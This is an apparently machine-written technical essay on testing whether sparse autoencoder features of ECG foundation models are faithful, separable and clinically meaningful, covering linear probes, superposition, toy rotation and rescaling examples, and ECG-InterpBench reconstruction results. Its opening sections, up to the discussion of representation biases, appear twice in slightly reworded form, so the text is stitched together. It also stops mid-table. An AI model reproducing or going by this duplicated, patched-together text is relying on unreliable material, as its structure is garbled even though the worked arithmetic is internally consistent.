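# How to test whether the representations of medical foundation models are faithful, separable into parts and clinically meaningful

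## What a representation is, and why accurate predictions do not show how it is organised

A medical foundation model is a neural network trained on a large amount of unlabelled medical data, such as heart traces, brain recordings, scans or health records, so that it can be reused for many tasks. The network converts each input into a long list of numbers, called the representation of that input. Other groups can then train small predictors on these representations instead of on the raw data. For example, one group might use the model to detect an irregular heartbeat and another might use it to predict heart failure.

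Much of the research examining such models uses two kinds of recording. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the chest and limbs, and an electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's through electrodes on the scalp.

Developers mostly judge these models by the accuracy of the predictors built on them. Duan and Qiu (2026), in *ECG-InterpBench*, a benchmark for ECG foundation models, argue that accuracy does not show how the representation is organised. This matters, they argue, because many predictors share one representation. If it encodes an artefact of the recording device or a quirk of one hospital's patients, every predictor built on it can inherit the fault. Finding such a fault requires separating the representation into parts and then testing whether the parts are meaningful.

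### Representations and linear probes

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into new ones. At a given layer, the representation of one input is a vector $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, whose $d$ numbers are called coordinates. In all six ECG models that Duan and Qiu examine, $d$ is 768 at the layers they study. The coordinates have no labels. A model may be trained, for example, to fill in hidden stretches of a trace, and that task does not require any single coordinate to correspond to something a cardiologist would recognise.

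Researchers usually start with a linear probe. They freeze the model and fit a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates, $\hat{y} = w \cdot x + c$, to a known quantity such as heart rate. If the sum predicts heart rate in new patients, the representation contains heart rate in a form that a weighted sum can extract. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018), written about brain recordings, calls such information "explicit" because a single downstream neuron could read it out. A failed probe is weaker evidence, because the representation may still contain heart rate in a form that no weighted sum can extract. A successful probe does not show where in the representation the information lies, because the weights $w$ may fall on three coordinates or on all 768.

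### More concepts than dimensions

If each coordinate stood for one concept, reading a representation would be easy. In most networks this fails, and a single coordinate responds to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offered an explanation that most later work builds on. They treat a concept as a direction in the space of representations. When several concepts are present, the network adds up their directions, each multiplied by its strength:

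$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

Here $f_j$ is the direction of concept $j$ and $a_j$ is its strength, which is zero for most concepts on most inputs. Superposition means that the number of concepts, $m$, exceeds the number of dimensions, $d$.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. An arrow of length 1 from the centre of a page represents each colour, and the three arrows are 120 degrees apart. If only one colour occurs at a time, the direction of the arrow identifies it. A full signal along one arrow also registers as −0.5 along each of the other two, but a network can remove this interference by setting negative values to zero. If all three colours occur at once, the arrows cancel, so the scheme works only when concepts are rare enough that they seldom occur together.

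Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn this arrangement. They gave a network five concepts of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When all the concepts were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90% absence, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far these results carry over to real networks. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* notes that some concepts also seem to need more than one direction.

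*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how common and important concepts in these toy models tend to get their own directions, while rare ones tend to share directions because packing them together adds less error. This matters more for medicine than the geometry does, because "important" here means important to the training objective. A finding that appears in one ECG in a thousand could be vital to a clinician and still share its direction with other concepts.

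### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a small network that researchers train on the representations of a frozen model, and it has two halves. The encoder turns a representation $x$ into a longer list of activations $z$, nearly all of them zero. The decoder rebuilds $x$ from the few that are left:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, z + b_d$$

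$W_e$ and $W_d$ are tables of learned weights, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest values. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in the space of representations. A feature is one of these directions together with its activation on each input, and the set of all the directions is the dictionary. The number of features is the dictionary width, and $k$ is the active budget. Duan and Qiu use a variant that applies the budget to a whole batch of inputs, so $k$ is the average number of active features per input, and one trace may use more features than another.

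For example, a dictionary might have four features with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The encoder uses the same directions as its weights, with zero offsets, and allows two active features. For the representation (3, 4, 6), it computes the values 3, 4, 6 and 5 and keeps the two largest, 6 and 5. The decoder then adds 6 × (0, 0, 1) and 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) to get (3, 4, 6), so two features are enough to recover all three coordinates exactly.

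The same encoder does badly on (3, 4, 2). Its values are now 3, 4, 2 and 5, it keeps the 5 and the 4, and the decoder returns (3, 8, 0), although activations of 5 and 2 on the right features would have been exact. Training exists to make such mistakes rare. It adjusts all the weights to reduce the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ over many inputs. In the older version of the method there is no fixed budget, and training minimises the error plus a penalty on the total activation:

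$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\big]$$

Neither objective includes clinical concepts or even the true directions $f_j$. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the method assumes that a dictionary which rebuilds the representation from few parts has found the parts the model uses. In their tests on artificial data, good rebuilding did not guarantee this.

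### Four questions about a decomposition

Suppose a researcher has trained an SAE on an ECG model and obtained a dictionary of several thousand features. She would want answers to four questions before trusting the dictionary.

1. Is the decomposition faithful to the representation it came from?
2. Do a few features hold each concept, or does the concept lie scattered over hundreds?
3. Do the features match things that clinicians already recognise and measure?
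4. Does a second analysis, with another random start or other patients, find the same features?

The word "faithful" covers two different measurements. Reconstruction fidelity is the share of the representation's variance that the SAE rebuilds:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than giving every patient the average vector. Functional faithfulness measures how little the model's output changes when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$. The two measures can differ widely. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) reports both for SAEs on two language models. One family of SAEs reconstructed about 81% of the variance on average, yet scored 0.98 on preserving the model's next-word predictions, where 1 would mean no loss. Most of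 the missing 19% evidently mattered little for that task. A reconstruction can also miss only a small part of the variance and still change the output substantially, if the output depends on that part.

Two common measures address the clinical question. Clinical accessibility is how strongly a single feature or coordinate tracks a clinical measurement in unseen patients, usually expressed as a correlation. Coverage is the share of measurements that at least one individual feature tracks above a set threshold. Both are also relevant to whether a few features hold a concept, since they allow only one feature per measurement.

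In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) distinguish predictive accuracy, which is how well a model captures the relationships in the data, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. They also consider relevance, which is whether an interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem that audience has chosen. A doctor treating one patient needs different insight from an engineer checking a classifier for discrimination. In these terms, faithfulness is descriptive accuracy, and the match with clinical knowledge is relevance. The question about a second analysis corresponds to what they call stability. They advise against interpreting any part of a model that changes under a small, reasonable change to the data or the model.

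Murdoch and colleagues treat predictive accuracy as relevant. We learn little about medicine from interpreting a model that predicts badly, however well the interpretation describes the model. Accuracy should therefore be required, but it is still unclear how much it reveals about the model's other properties. A model can also predict well for a bad reason, for instance by recognising the patient instead of the disease.

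### Why accuracy leaves the organisation open

Two small changes to a toy representation are enough to argue that accuracy alone shows nothing about how a representation is organised.

Suppose the representation of an ECG consists of two numbers, the heart rate $a$ and the QRS duration $b$, which is the time the electrical signal takes to spread through the heart's main pumping chambers. Both are scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and we assume they vary independently, which is only roughly true of real patients. Each concept can then be read exactly from its own coordinate, with a correlation of 1.00.

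Rotate this representation by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are

$$u = \frac{a + b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{b - a}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Any linear predictor can give the same output after the rotation if its weights are adjusted. If a risk score was $2a + b$, then $(3u - v)/\sqrt{2}$ gives exactly the same score for every patient. But $u$ now correlates 0.71 with both heart rate and QRS duration, and $v$ has the same correlations with one sign reversed. Someone who inspects single coordinates therefore finds a mixture of the two quantities in each, where they used to be separate. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves that, after any rotation, a probe on all the coordinates can reproduce its old output exactly, while a probe on a few coordinates has no such guarantee. With more dimensions, a concept can become even harder to find in single coordinates. A rotation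 that spreads one concept evenly over 768 independent coordinates of equal variance leaves a correlation of $1/\sqrt{768}$, about 0.04, with each of them.

Dividing QRS duration in the original pair by ten gives the representation $(a, 0.1b)$. A linear predictor can make the same predictions by multiplying its second weight by ten, but the variance of the second coordinate falls from 1 to 0.01. In the original representation, a decomposition that ignored QRS duration would lose half the total variance, giving an $R^2$ of 0.50. After the rescaling, it would lose only 0.01 out of 1.01, giving an $R^2$ of 0.99. An SAE that can use only a few features would therefore barely reduce its reconstruction error by using one for QRS duration.

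The two changes also combine, with a result that neither produces alone.

| Representation | Linear predictor of both concepts | Best correlation of one coordinate with QRS duration | $R^2$ if a decomposition drops QRS duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | exact | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | exact | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| QRS duration shrunk tenfold | exact | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shrunk, then rotated | exact | 0.10 | 0.99 |

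In the last row, a linear probe still recovers QRS duration without error, although each coordinate contains very little information about it. A decomposition could omit QRS duration and still get an excellent fidelity score.

The same holds in any number of dimensions. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show that if we transform a layer's activations by any invertible matrix $A$ and the next layer's weights by $A^{-1}$, the output stays the same. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the full set of solutions for linear networks with two layers. They could arrange the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without raising the network's error above its minimum. This freedom to rearrange representations remained even in networks that performed well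 on new data or were robust to noise in the inputs.

Training can make a network represent one useful concept much more weakly than another. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report two properties of its input, one simple and one complicated, and got both right on all the test data. In the layer just before the output, the simple property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complicated one for about 5%, though both served the same function there. The main dimensions of variation in that layer sorted the inputs by the simple property and showed almost no sign of the other. The gap was partly due to the order of learning, and it narrowed when the experimenters taught the complicated property first. A property's frequency in the training data had a similar effect. I would expect frequency to be the factor that matters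 most for rare clinical findings, if the effect holds for medical models.

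## What a representation is, and why accurate predictions do not show how it is organised

A medical foundation model is a neural network trained on a large amount of unlabelled medical data, such as heart traces, brain recordings, scans or health records, which others can then reuse for many tasks. The network converts each input into a long list of numbers, called the representation of that input. Users then train small predictors on these representations instead of on the raw data. For example, one group can use a model's representations to detect an irregular heartbeat, while another uses them to predict heart failure.

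Much of the research on examining such models uses electrocardiograms (ECGs) and electroencephalograms (EEGs). An ECG records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the chest and limbs, and an EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

Developers mostly judge these models by the accuracy of the predictors built on them. Duan and Qiu (2026), in *ECG-InterpBench*, a benchmark for ECG foundation models, object that accuracy does not show how the representation is organised. They worry that because many predictors share one representation, every one of them can inherit a fault in it, such as an artefact of the recording device or a quirk of one hospital's patients. Finding such a fault requires separating the representation into parts and testing whether those parts mean anything.

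### Representations and linear probes

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into new ones. At a given layer, the representation of one input is a vector $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, whose $d$ numbers are called coordinates. In all six ECG models that Duan and Qiu examine, $d$ is 768 at the layers they study. The coordinates are not labelled. A model may be trained, for example, to fill in hidden stretches of a trace, and that task does not require any single coordinate to mean anything to a cardiologist.

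The usual first tool is a linear probe. The researcher freezes the model and fits a weighted sum of the coordinates, $\hat{y} = w \cdot x + c$, to a known quantity such as heart rate. If the sum predicts heart rate on new patients, the representation contains heart rate in a form that a weighted sum can extract. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018), which concerns brain recordings, calls such information "explicit", since a single downstream neuron could read it out. A failed probe proves less, because the information may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract. A successful probe doesn't show where the information is located, because the weights $w$ may fall on three coordinates or on all 768.

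### More concepts than dimensions

If each coordinate stood for one concept, reading a representation would be easy. Often this fails, and a single coordinate responds to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explored an explanation on which much later work builds. They treat a concept as a direction in the space of representations. When several concepts are present, their directions add up, each multiplied by its strength:

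$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

Here $f_j$ is the direction of concept $j$ and $a_j$ is its strength, which is zero for most concepts on most inputs. Superposition occurs when the number of concepts $m$ exceeds the number of dimensions $d$.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. Each colour is represented by an arrow of length 1 from the centre of a page, with the three arrows 120 degrees apart. If only one colour occurs at a time, the direction of the arrow identifies it. A full signal along one arrow also registers as −0.5 along each of the other two, but a network can remove this interference by setting negative values to zero. If all three colours occur at once, the arrows cancel out and the colours can't be identified. The scheme works only when the concepts are rare enough that they seldom occur together.

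Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements through training. They gave a network five concepts of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the concepts were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. They caution that it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* notes that some concepts also seem to need more than one direction.

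According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), these toy models tend to give common and important concepts separate directions, while rare concepts can overlap with less increase in the training loss. "Important" here means important to the training objective, so a finding that appears in one ECG in a thousand could be vital to a clinician and still be given a direction that overlaps with others.

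### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a small network that researchers train on the representations of a frozen model, and it has two halves. The encoder turns a representation $x$ into a list of activations $z$, usually much longer than $x$ and nearly all zeros. The decoder rebuilds $x$ from the few that are left:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, z + b_d$$

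$W_e$ and $W_d$ are tables of learned weights, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in the space of representations, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. A feature is one direction together with its activation on each input. The number of features is the dictionary width, and $k$ is the active budget. Duan and Qiu use a variant that applies the budget to a batch of inputs, so $k$ is the average number of active features per input and one trace may use more than another.

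For example, suppose a dictionary has four features with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The encoder uses the same directions as its weights, all offsets are zero, and two features can be active at once. For the representation (3, 4, 6), the encoder computes the feature values 3, 4, 6 and 5 and keeps the two largest, 6 and 5. The decoder then adds 6 × (0, 0, 1) and 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0), which gives (3, 4, 6) again, so two active features reproduce all three coordinates without loss.

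The same encoder does badly on (3, 4, 2). Its values are now 3, 4, 2 and 5, it keeps the 5 and the 4, and the decoder returns (3, 8, 0), although activations of 5 and 2 on the right features would have been exact. Training exists to make such mistakes rare. It adjusts all the weights to reduce the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ over many inputs. In the older version of the method there is no fixed budget, and training minimises the error plus a penalty on the total activation:

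$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\big]$$

Neither objective includes clinical concepts, or even the true directions $f_j$. The method assumes that a dictionary which rebuilds the representation from few parts will have found the parts the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) point out this assumption in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, and in their tests on artificial data, good rebuilding did not guarantee that the dictionary had found those parts.

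### Four questions about a decomposition

Suppose a researcher has trained an SAE on an ECG model and obtained a dictionary of several thousand features. She would want answers to four questions before trusting the dictionary.

1. Is the decomposition faithful to what the model encodes?
2. Do a few features hold each concept, or does the concept lie scattered over hundreds?
3. Do the features match things that clinicians already recognise and measure?
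4. Does a second analysis, with another random start or other patients, find the same features?

The word "faithful" covers two different measurements. Reconstruction fidelity is the share of the representation's variance that the SAE rebuilds:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than giving every patient the average vector. Functional faithfulness is how little the model's output changes when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$. The two measures can differ. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) reports both for SAEs on two language models. One family of SAEs reconstructed about 81% of the variance on average, yet scored 0.98 on preserving the model's next-word predictions, where 1 would mean no loss. Most of the missing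 19% evidently mattered little for that task. In other cases, the missing part can be small but still change the output substantially because the output depends on it.

Two metrics are commonly used to test whether a representation is clinically meaningful. Clinical accessibility is how strongly a single feature or coordinate tracks a clinical measurement in unseen patients, usually expressed as a correlation. Coverage is the share of clinical measurements that at least one feature tracks above a set threshold. Both metrics allow only one feature per measurement, so they also give evidence about whether a concept is concentrated in a few features.

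In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) distinguish predictive accuracy, which is how well a model captures the relationships in the data, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. They call an interpretation relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into the problem at hand. A doctor treating one patient needs a different insight from an engineer checking a classifier for discrimination. In these terms, faithfulness is descriptive accuracy, and the match with clinical knowledge is relevance. The question about a second analysis corresponds to what they call stability. They advise against interpreting any part of a model that changes after a small and reasonable change to the data or the model.

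Murdoch and colleagues treat predictive accuracy as relevant to interpretation. If a model predicts badly, even an interpretation that describes it well is a poor guide to medicine. Accuracy should therefore be required, but a model can also predict well for a bad reason, for instance by recognising the patient instead of the disease. The remaining question is how much anyone can infer from accuracy about how the model's representation is organised.

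### Why accuracy leaves the organisation open

Two small changes to a toy representation are enough to show that accuracy does not determine organisation.

Suppose the representation of an ECG consists of two numbers, the heart rate $a$ and the QRS duration $b$, which is the time the electrical signal takes to spread through the heart's main pumping chambers. Both are scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and we assume, as a simplification, that they vary independently. Each concept can then be read directly from its own coordinate, with a correlation of 1.00.

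Rotate this representation by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are

$$u = \frac{a + b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{b - a}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Any linear predictor can give the same predictions after this change if its weights are adjusted. If a risk score was $2a + b$, then $(3u - v)/\sqrt{2}$ gives exactly the same score for every patient. But each coordinate now mixes heart rate and QRS duration, where before it measured only one of them. The correlation of $u$ with each is 0.71, and $v$ has the same correlations with one sign reversed. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves more generally that a probe on all the coordinates can reproduce its old output exactly after any rotation, but a probe on a few coordinates is not guaranteed to. The mixing gets worse with more dimensions. A rotation that spreads one concept evenly over 768 coordinates of equal variance leaves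 a correlation of $1/\sqrt{768}$, about 0.04, with each of them.

Shrinking QRS duration tenfold in the original pair gives the representation $(a, 0.1b)$. Multiplying the predictor's second weight by ten restores its original output, but the variance of the second coordinate has fallen from 1 to 0.01. A decomposition that ignored QRS duration would lose half the total variance of the original representation, giving an $R^2$ of 0.50. After the shrinking, it would lose only 0.01 out of 1.01, giving an $R^2$ of 0.99. An SAE with a tight limit on its features would therefore gain almost no reconstruction accuracy by using one for QRS duration.

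The damage is greatest when both changes happen together.

| Representation | Linear predictor of both concepts | Best correlation of one coordinate with QRS duration | $R^2$ if a decomposition drops QRS duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | exact | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | exact | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| QRS duration shrunk tenfold | exact | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shrunk, then rotated | exact | 0.10 | 0.99 |

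In the last row, a linear probe still recovers QRS duration without error, even though each coordinate reflects it only weakly, if at all. But a decomposition could omit QRS duration and still get an excellent fidelity score.

The same holds for any number of dimensions. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) show in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that if we transform a layer's activations by any invertible matrix $A$ and the next layer's weights by $A^{-1}$, the output stays the same. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the full set of solutions for two-layer linear networks. They had enough freedom to arrange the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task with the smallest possible error. Neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noise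 in the inputs removed this freedom.

Networks are not ordinarily trained to draw elephants, but ordinary training may still shrink a useful concept tenfold. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report one simple and one complicated property of its input, and got both right on all the test data. In the layer just before the output, the simple property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complicated one for about 5%, though both served the same function there. The layer's main dimensions of variation separated the inputs by the simple property but did not clearly reflect the complicated one. The gap narrowed when the experimenters taught the complicated property first, so the order of learning was part of the cause. A property's frequency in the training data had a similar effect, which could matter a good deal for rare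 clinical findings if it holds in medical models.

### Where the argument stops

The shrinking example assumes that the predictor can use weights of any size without penalty, which many probes cannot. Ridge regression, a common choice, discourages large weights by adding a penalty of $\lambda \sum_j w_j^2$ to its error. With $\lambda = 0.1$ on the mean squared error, a ridge probe predicts the original QRS coordinate with an $R^2$ of 0.99, but the shrunken one with an $R^2$ of only 0.17. *Robust Regression over Averaged Uncertainty* (2023) notes that ridge shrinks weights most along the directions with the least variance. Early stopping can have a similar effect without a penalty because, according to Kornblith and colleagues, gradient descent converges first along the directions with the most variance. The accuracy of such probes therefore gives some information about scale.

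The usual remedy, given in the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), is to standardise every input before fitting. This fixes $(a, 0.1b)$ but not the last row of the table, where both coordinates already have the same variance and the weak direction runs diagonally between them. Scale can also affect what later predictors learn. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found that the strength of a property in the representation affected which properties a later classifier relied on.

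SAEs are also sensitive to scale. Sarawatula and Klindt rescaled all directions to equal variance before training, which would restore QRS duration to full size in the toy example. In one family of SAEs, the accuracy of probes on a single feature rose from 0.76 to 0.81, but the share of variance the SAEs reconstructed fell from 0.81 to 0.77. In a second family, single-feature accuracy also rose, but two other measures of interpretability did not change significantly. Rescaling also makes noisy directions count as much as informative ones during training.

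Rotation is a weaker objection to SAEs than to single coordinates. An SAE learns its own directions, so if every representation is turned by some rotation $Q$, a dictionary turned the same way produces the same activations and the same error. Training should find the turned dictionary about as easily as the original, but not exactly, because Adam, the training algorithm that Duan and Qiu use, adjusts each weight separately and so is affected by rotation. This is a reason to examine features as well as coordinates, but it does not guarantee that the features will be heart rate and QRS duration. If the two values are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, their joint distribution looks the same from every angle, so sparsity cannot identify their directions. Heart rate is also present in every ECG, which makes it less like the rare concepts for which SAEs were designed.

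Training also narrows the freedom that the algebra allows. Braun and colleagues found that robustness to noise in the network's own weights forces a two-layer linear network into representations that reflect its task, up to a rotation. Kornblith and colleagues observed that networks trained from different random starts develop similar large directions of variation. Accurate models might therefore tend to be well organised in practice, but the tendency might also be weak or reversed. Algebra alone cannot show which is true, so researchers need to measure accuracy and organisation separately in each of a set of trained models. They have begun to make that comparison, including by having people try to understand the features.

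## ECG-InterpBench and how well sparse features rebuild six heart-signal models

In ECG-InterpBench, Duan and Qiu train SAEs on six published, frozen ECG models and measure reconstruction fidelity, clinical accessibility and whether a new training run finds the same features. Reconstruction comes first because the other two results mean little if the SAE has lost most of the representation.

### The models, the data and the grid

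Duan and Qiu train and test the SAEs on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 twelve-lead ECGs. The leads are standard views of the heart that a machine computes from the electrodes. The split is 15,149 ECGs for training, 3,325 for validation and 3,325 for testing, and no patient appears in more than one group. Otherwise an SAE could do well on a test ECG partly because it had trained on another ECG from the same person.

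Each ECG model keeps the input format that its developers chose.

| Model | Pretraining task | Input (leads × samples) |
|---|---|---|
| CARDIAC-FM | Predict cardiovascular risk from ECGs and heart MRI scans | 12 × 5,000 |
| CSFM | Learn from several kinds of heart recording together | 12 × 2,500 |
| ECG-FM | Identify hidden stretches of signal and tell recordings apart | 12 × 5,000 |
| ECG-JEPA | Predict the representation of hidden parts of a trace | 8 × 2,500 |
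| HuBERT-ECG | Predict which cluster a hidden stretch belongs to | 12 × 2,500 |
| ST-MEM | Fill in signal hidden across time and leads | 12 × 2,250 |

Layers are harder to compare because CSFM has six to examine and the other models have twelve. Duan and Qiu therefore choose layers by relative depth: the first, the last, and those nearest to a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through. The halfway layer is the fourth in CSFM and the seventh in the others.

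ECG-InterpBench trains SAEs at five depths in each of six ECG models. The SAEs have 768, 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 or 24,576 features, which is 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 times the number of coordinates. It repeats every training run with three seeds, which makes 450 SAEs. These form 75 blocks of six SAEs that share the same depth, width, budget and seed and differ only in the ECG model.

Without this matching, a difference in scores could come from the SAEs instead of the ECG models. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) warn in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a study of language models, that comparing reconstruction error across widths is unfair because a wider dictionary achieves a low error more easily. A researcher who picked the best-scoring SAE for each ECG model would have the same problem.

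Even with SAEs of equal capacity, some models are harder to rebuild than others. Gao and colleagues also found that, at a fixed active budget, larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. A model that encoded only heart rate would be very easy to rebuild and would beat a much richer model on this measure. A high reconstruction score therefore means that a given SAE can compress the representation well, which helps anyone studying the model through that SAE but doesn't in itself make the model better.

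### How the active budget works

The batch-wide budget comes from BatchTopK, a rule that Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced for language models in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. It pools the activations of a batch of $n$ inputs and keeps the $n \times k$ largest, regardless of which input they come from.

Suppose the budget is two features per trace and a batch contains two traces. The first has feature activations of 9, 7, 6 and 1, and the second has 5, 2, 1 and 0. TopK would keep 9 and 7 for the first trace and 5 and 2 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which are three from the first trace (9, 7 and 6) and one from the second (5). In Bussmann and colleagues' tests on the language model GPT-2 Small, some inputs activated a single feature and others more than 80, and reconstruction was better than with TopK at the same average budget.

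The drawback is that a trace's features depend on the other traces in its batch. The second trace would keep three features instead of one if it shared its batch with a trace whose activations were weaker, at 3, 0.5, 0 and 0. Bussmann and colleagues avoid this after training by switching to a fixed threshold, which is the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged over a number of batches. Duan and Qiu keep the batch rule at test time and process the test records in a fixed order, 256 to a batch. This makes their results repeatable, but anyone who wanted to read the features of one patient's ECG would need a fixed threshold or something like it.

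In the main experiment, the budget at every width is an average of 96 activations per trace. Each batch holds 256 traces, so the SAE keeps 24,576 activations per batch.

### One score per model

Every model has 25 combinations of depth and width, each with three seeds. To summarise the widths, Duan and Qiu use the average height of the score curve on a logarithmic scale of width:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_E(m) = \frac{1}{5}\int_0^5 m(2^t)\,dt$$

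Here $m(E)$ is the score of a dictionary with $768E$ features, and $t$ is the number of times the width has doubled from 768. The name refers to the area under this curve and is unrelated to AUROC. Duan and Qiu have only five points on the curve, so they join them with straight lines.

Averaged over all models, depths and seeds, the $R^2$ values on the validation records are 0.968, 0.953, 0.949, 0.947 and 0.948, from the narrowest dictionary to the widest. Two of the five doublings lie between the first two points, and one lies between each later pair. Joining the points with straight lines therefore amounts to a weighted average:

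$$0.2(0.968) + 0.3(0.953) + 0.2(0.949) + 0.2(0.947) + 0.1(0.948) = 0.9535$$

The unweighted average, 0.953, is almost the same because the curve is so flat. The weights matter more for scores that change steeply with width, since the widest dictionary gets only a tenth of the total weight.

Duan and Qiu estimate uncertainty by resampling the 2,862 test patients 2,000 times. Each time, they draw patients at random with replacement, keep all the records of each patient drawn, and recompute the scores. The spread of the results gives a 95% interval. They score all six models on the same draws, so a draw with many noisy traces affects every model, and its effect partly cancels out in the difference between any two.

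These intervals account only for the choice of test patients. The SAEs stay fixed, so the intervals do not measure how much a score would change with retrained SAEs or another hospital's records. Duan and Qiu run a separate analysis that resamples depths and seeds.

### HuBERT-ECG comes first

The models rank in a clear order by test score, averaged over widths, depths and seeds. The last column converts the lost variance into a number of coordinates, a conversion Duan and Qiu do not make. They standardise the coordinates, so each contributes about 1 to a total variance of 768, and a loss of 1.5% equals $0.015 \times 768$, or about 11.5 coordinates' worth.

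| Model | $R^2$ (AUC$_E$) | Variance lost, in coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.985 | 11.5 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.972 | 21.5 |
| CSFM | 0.964 | 27.6 |
| ECG-FM | 0.940 | 46.1 |
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.936 | 49.2 |
| ST-MEM | 0.916 | 64.5 |

The models' ranking depends very little on which test patients are drawn. HuBERT-ECG came first in all 2,000 draws, and both ends of its interval round to 0.985. All 15 pairwise differences between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The ranking was also the same at all five widths.

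An SAE with an $R^2$ as high as 0.985 could still lose several of the 49 clinical measurements that the benchmark tests. If eleven independent measurements each had their own coordinate, an SAE could drop all eleven and still score about 0.985. Dropping one would lower the score by 0.0013, or by less if that measurement lay along a weak diagonal direction, as in the toy example.

At least part of the variance that the SAEs miss may be clinical, because regressions on all of an SAE's features recover the 49 measurements somewhat less well than regressions on the original representation. The results above do not show that the SAEs drop clinical information.

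The benchmark's fidelity score also doesn't measure functional faithfulness, because Duan and Qiu do not feed the rebuilt representation back into the ECG model. Gao and colleagues ran that test on a language model, GPT-4, by replacing a layer's output with that of a 16-million-feature SAE. The SAE scored 98.2% on the usual fidelity measure, but this measure compares the damage done by the SAE with the damage done by deleting the layer's output, which is an easy standard to beat. By another measure, the replacement lowered GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

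*SAEBench* (Karvonen et al., 2025), a benchmark of language-model SAEs, found more generally that gains on such proxy measures did not reliably improve practical performance. One design, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, did slightly worse on the proxies but much better at separating features from each other.

### Dead features

Width has little effect on reconstruction but strongly affects how much of the dictionary the SAE uses. The table shows averages over all six models on the validation records, and its last column can be calculated from the width and dead-feature columns.

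| Dictionary width | Mean $R^2$ | Dead features | Features still in use (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.968 | 1.9% | 750 |
| 3,072 | 0.953 | 4.2% | 2,940 |
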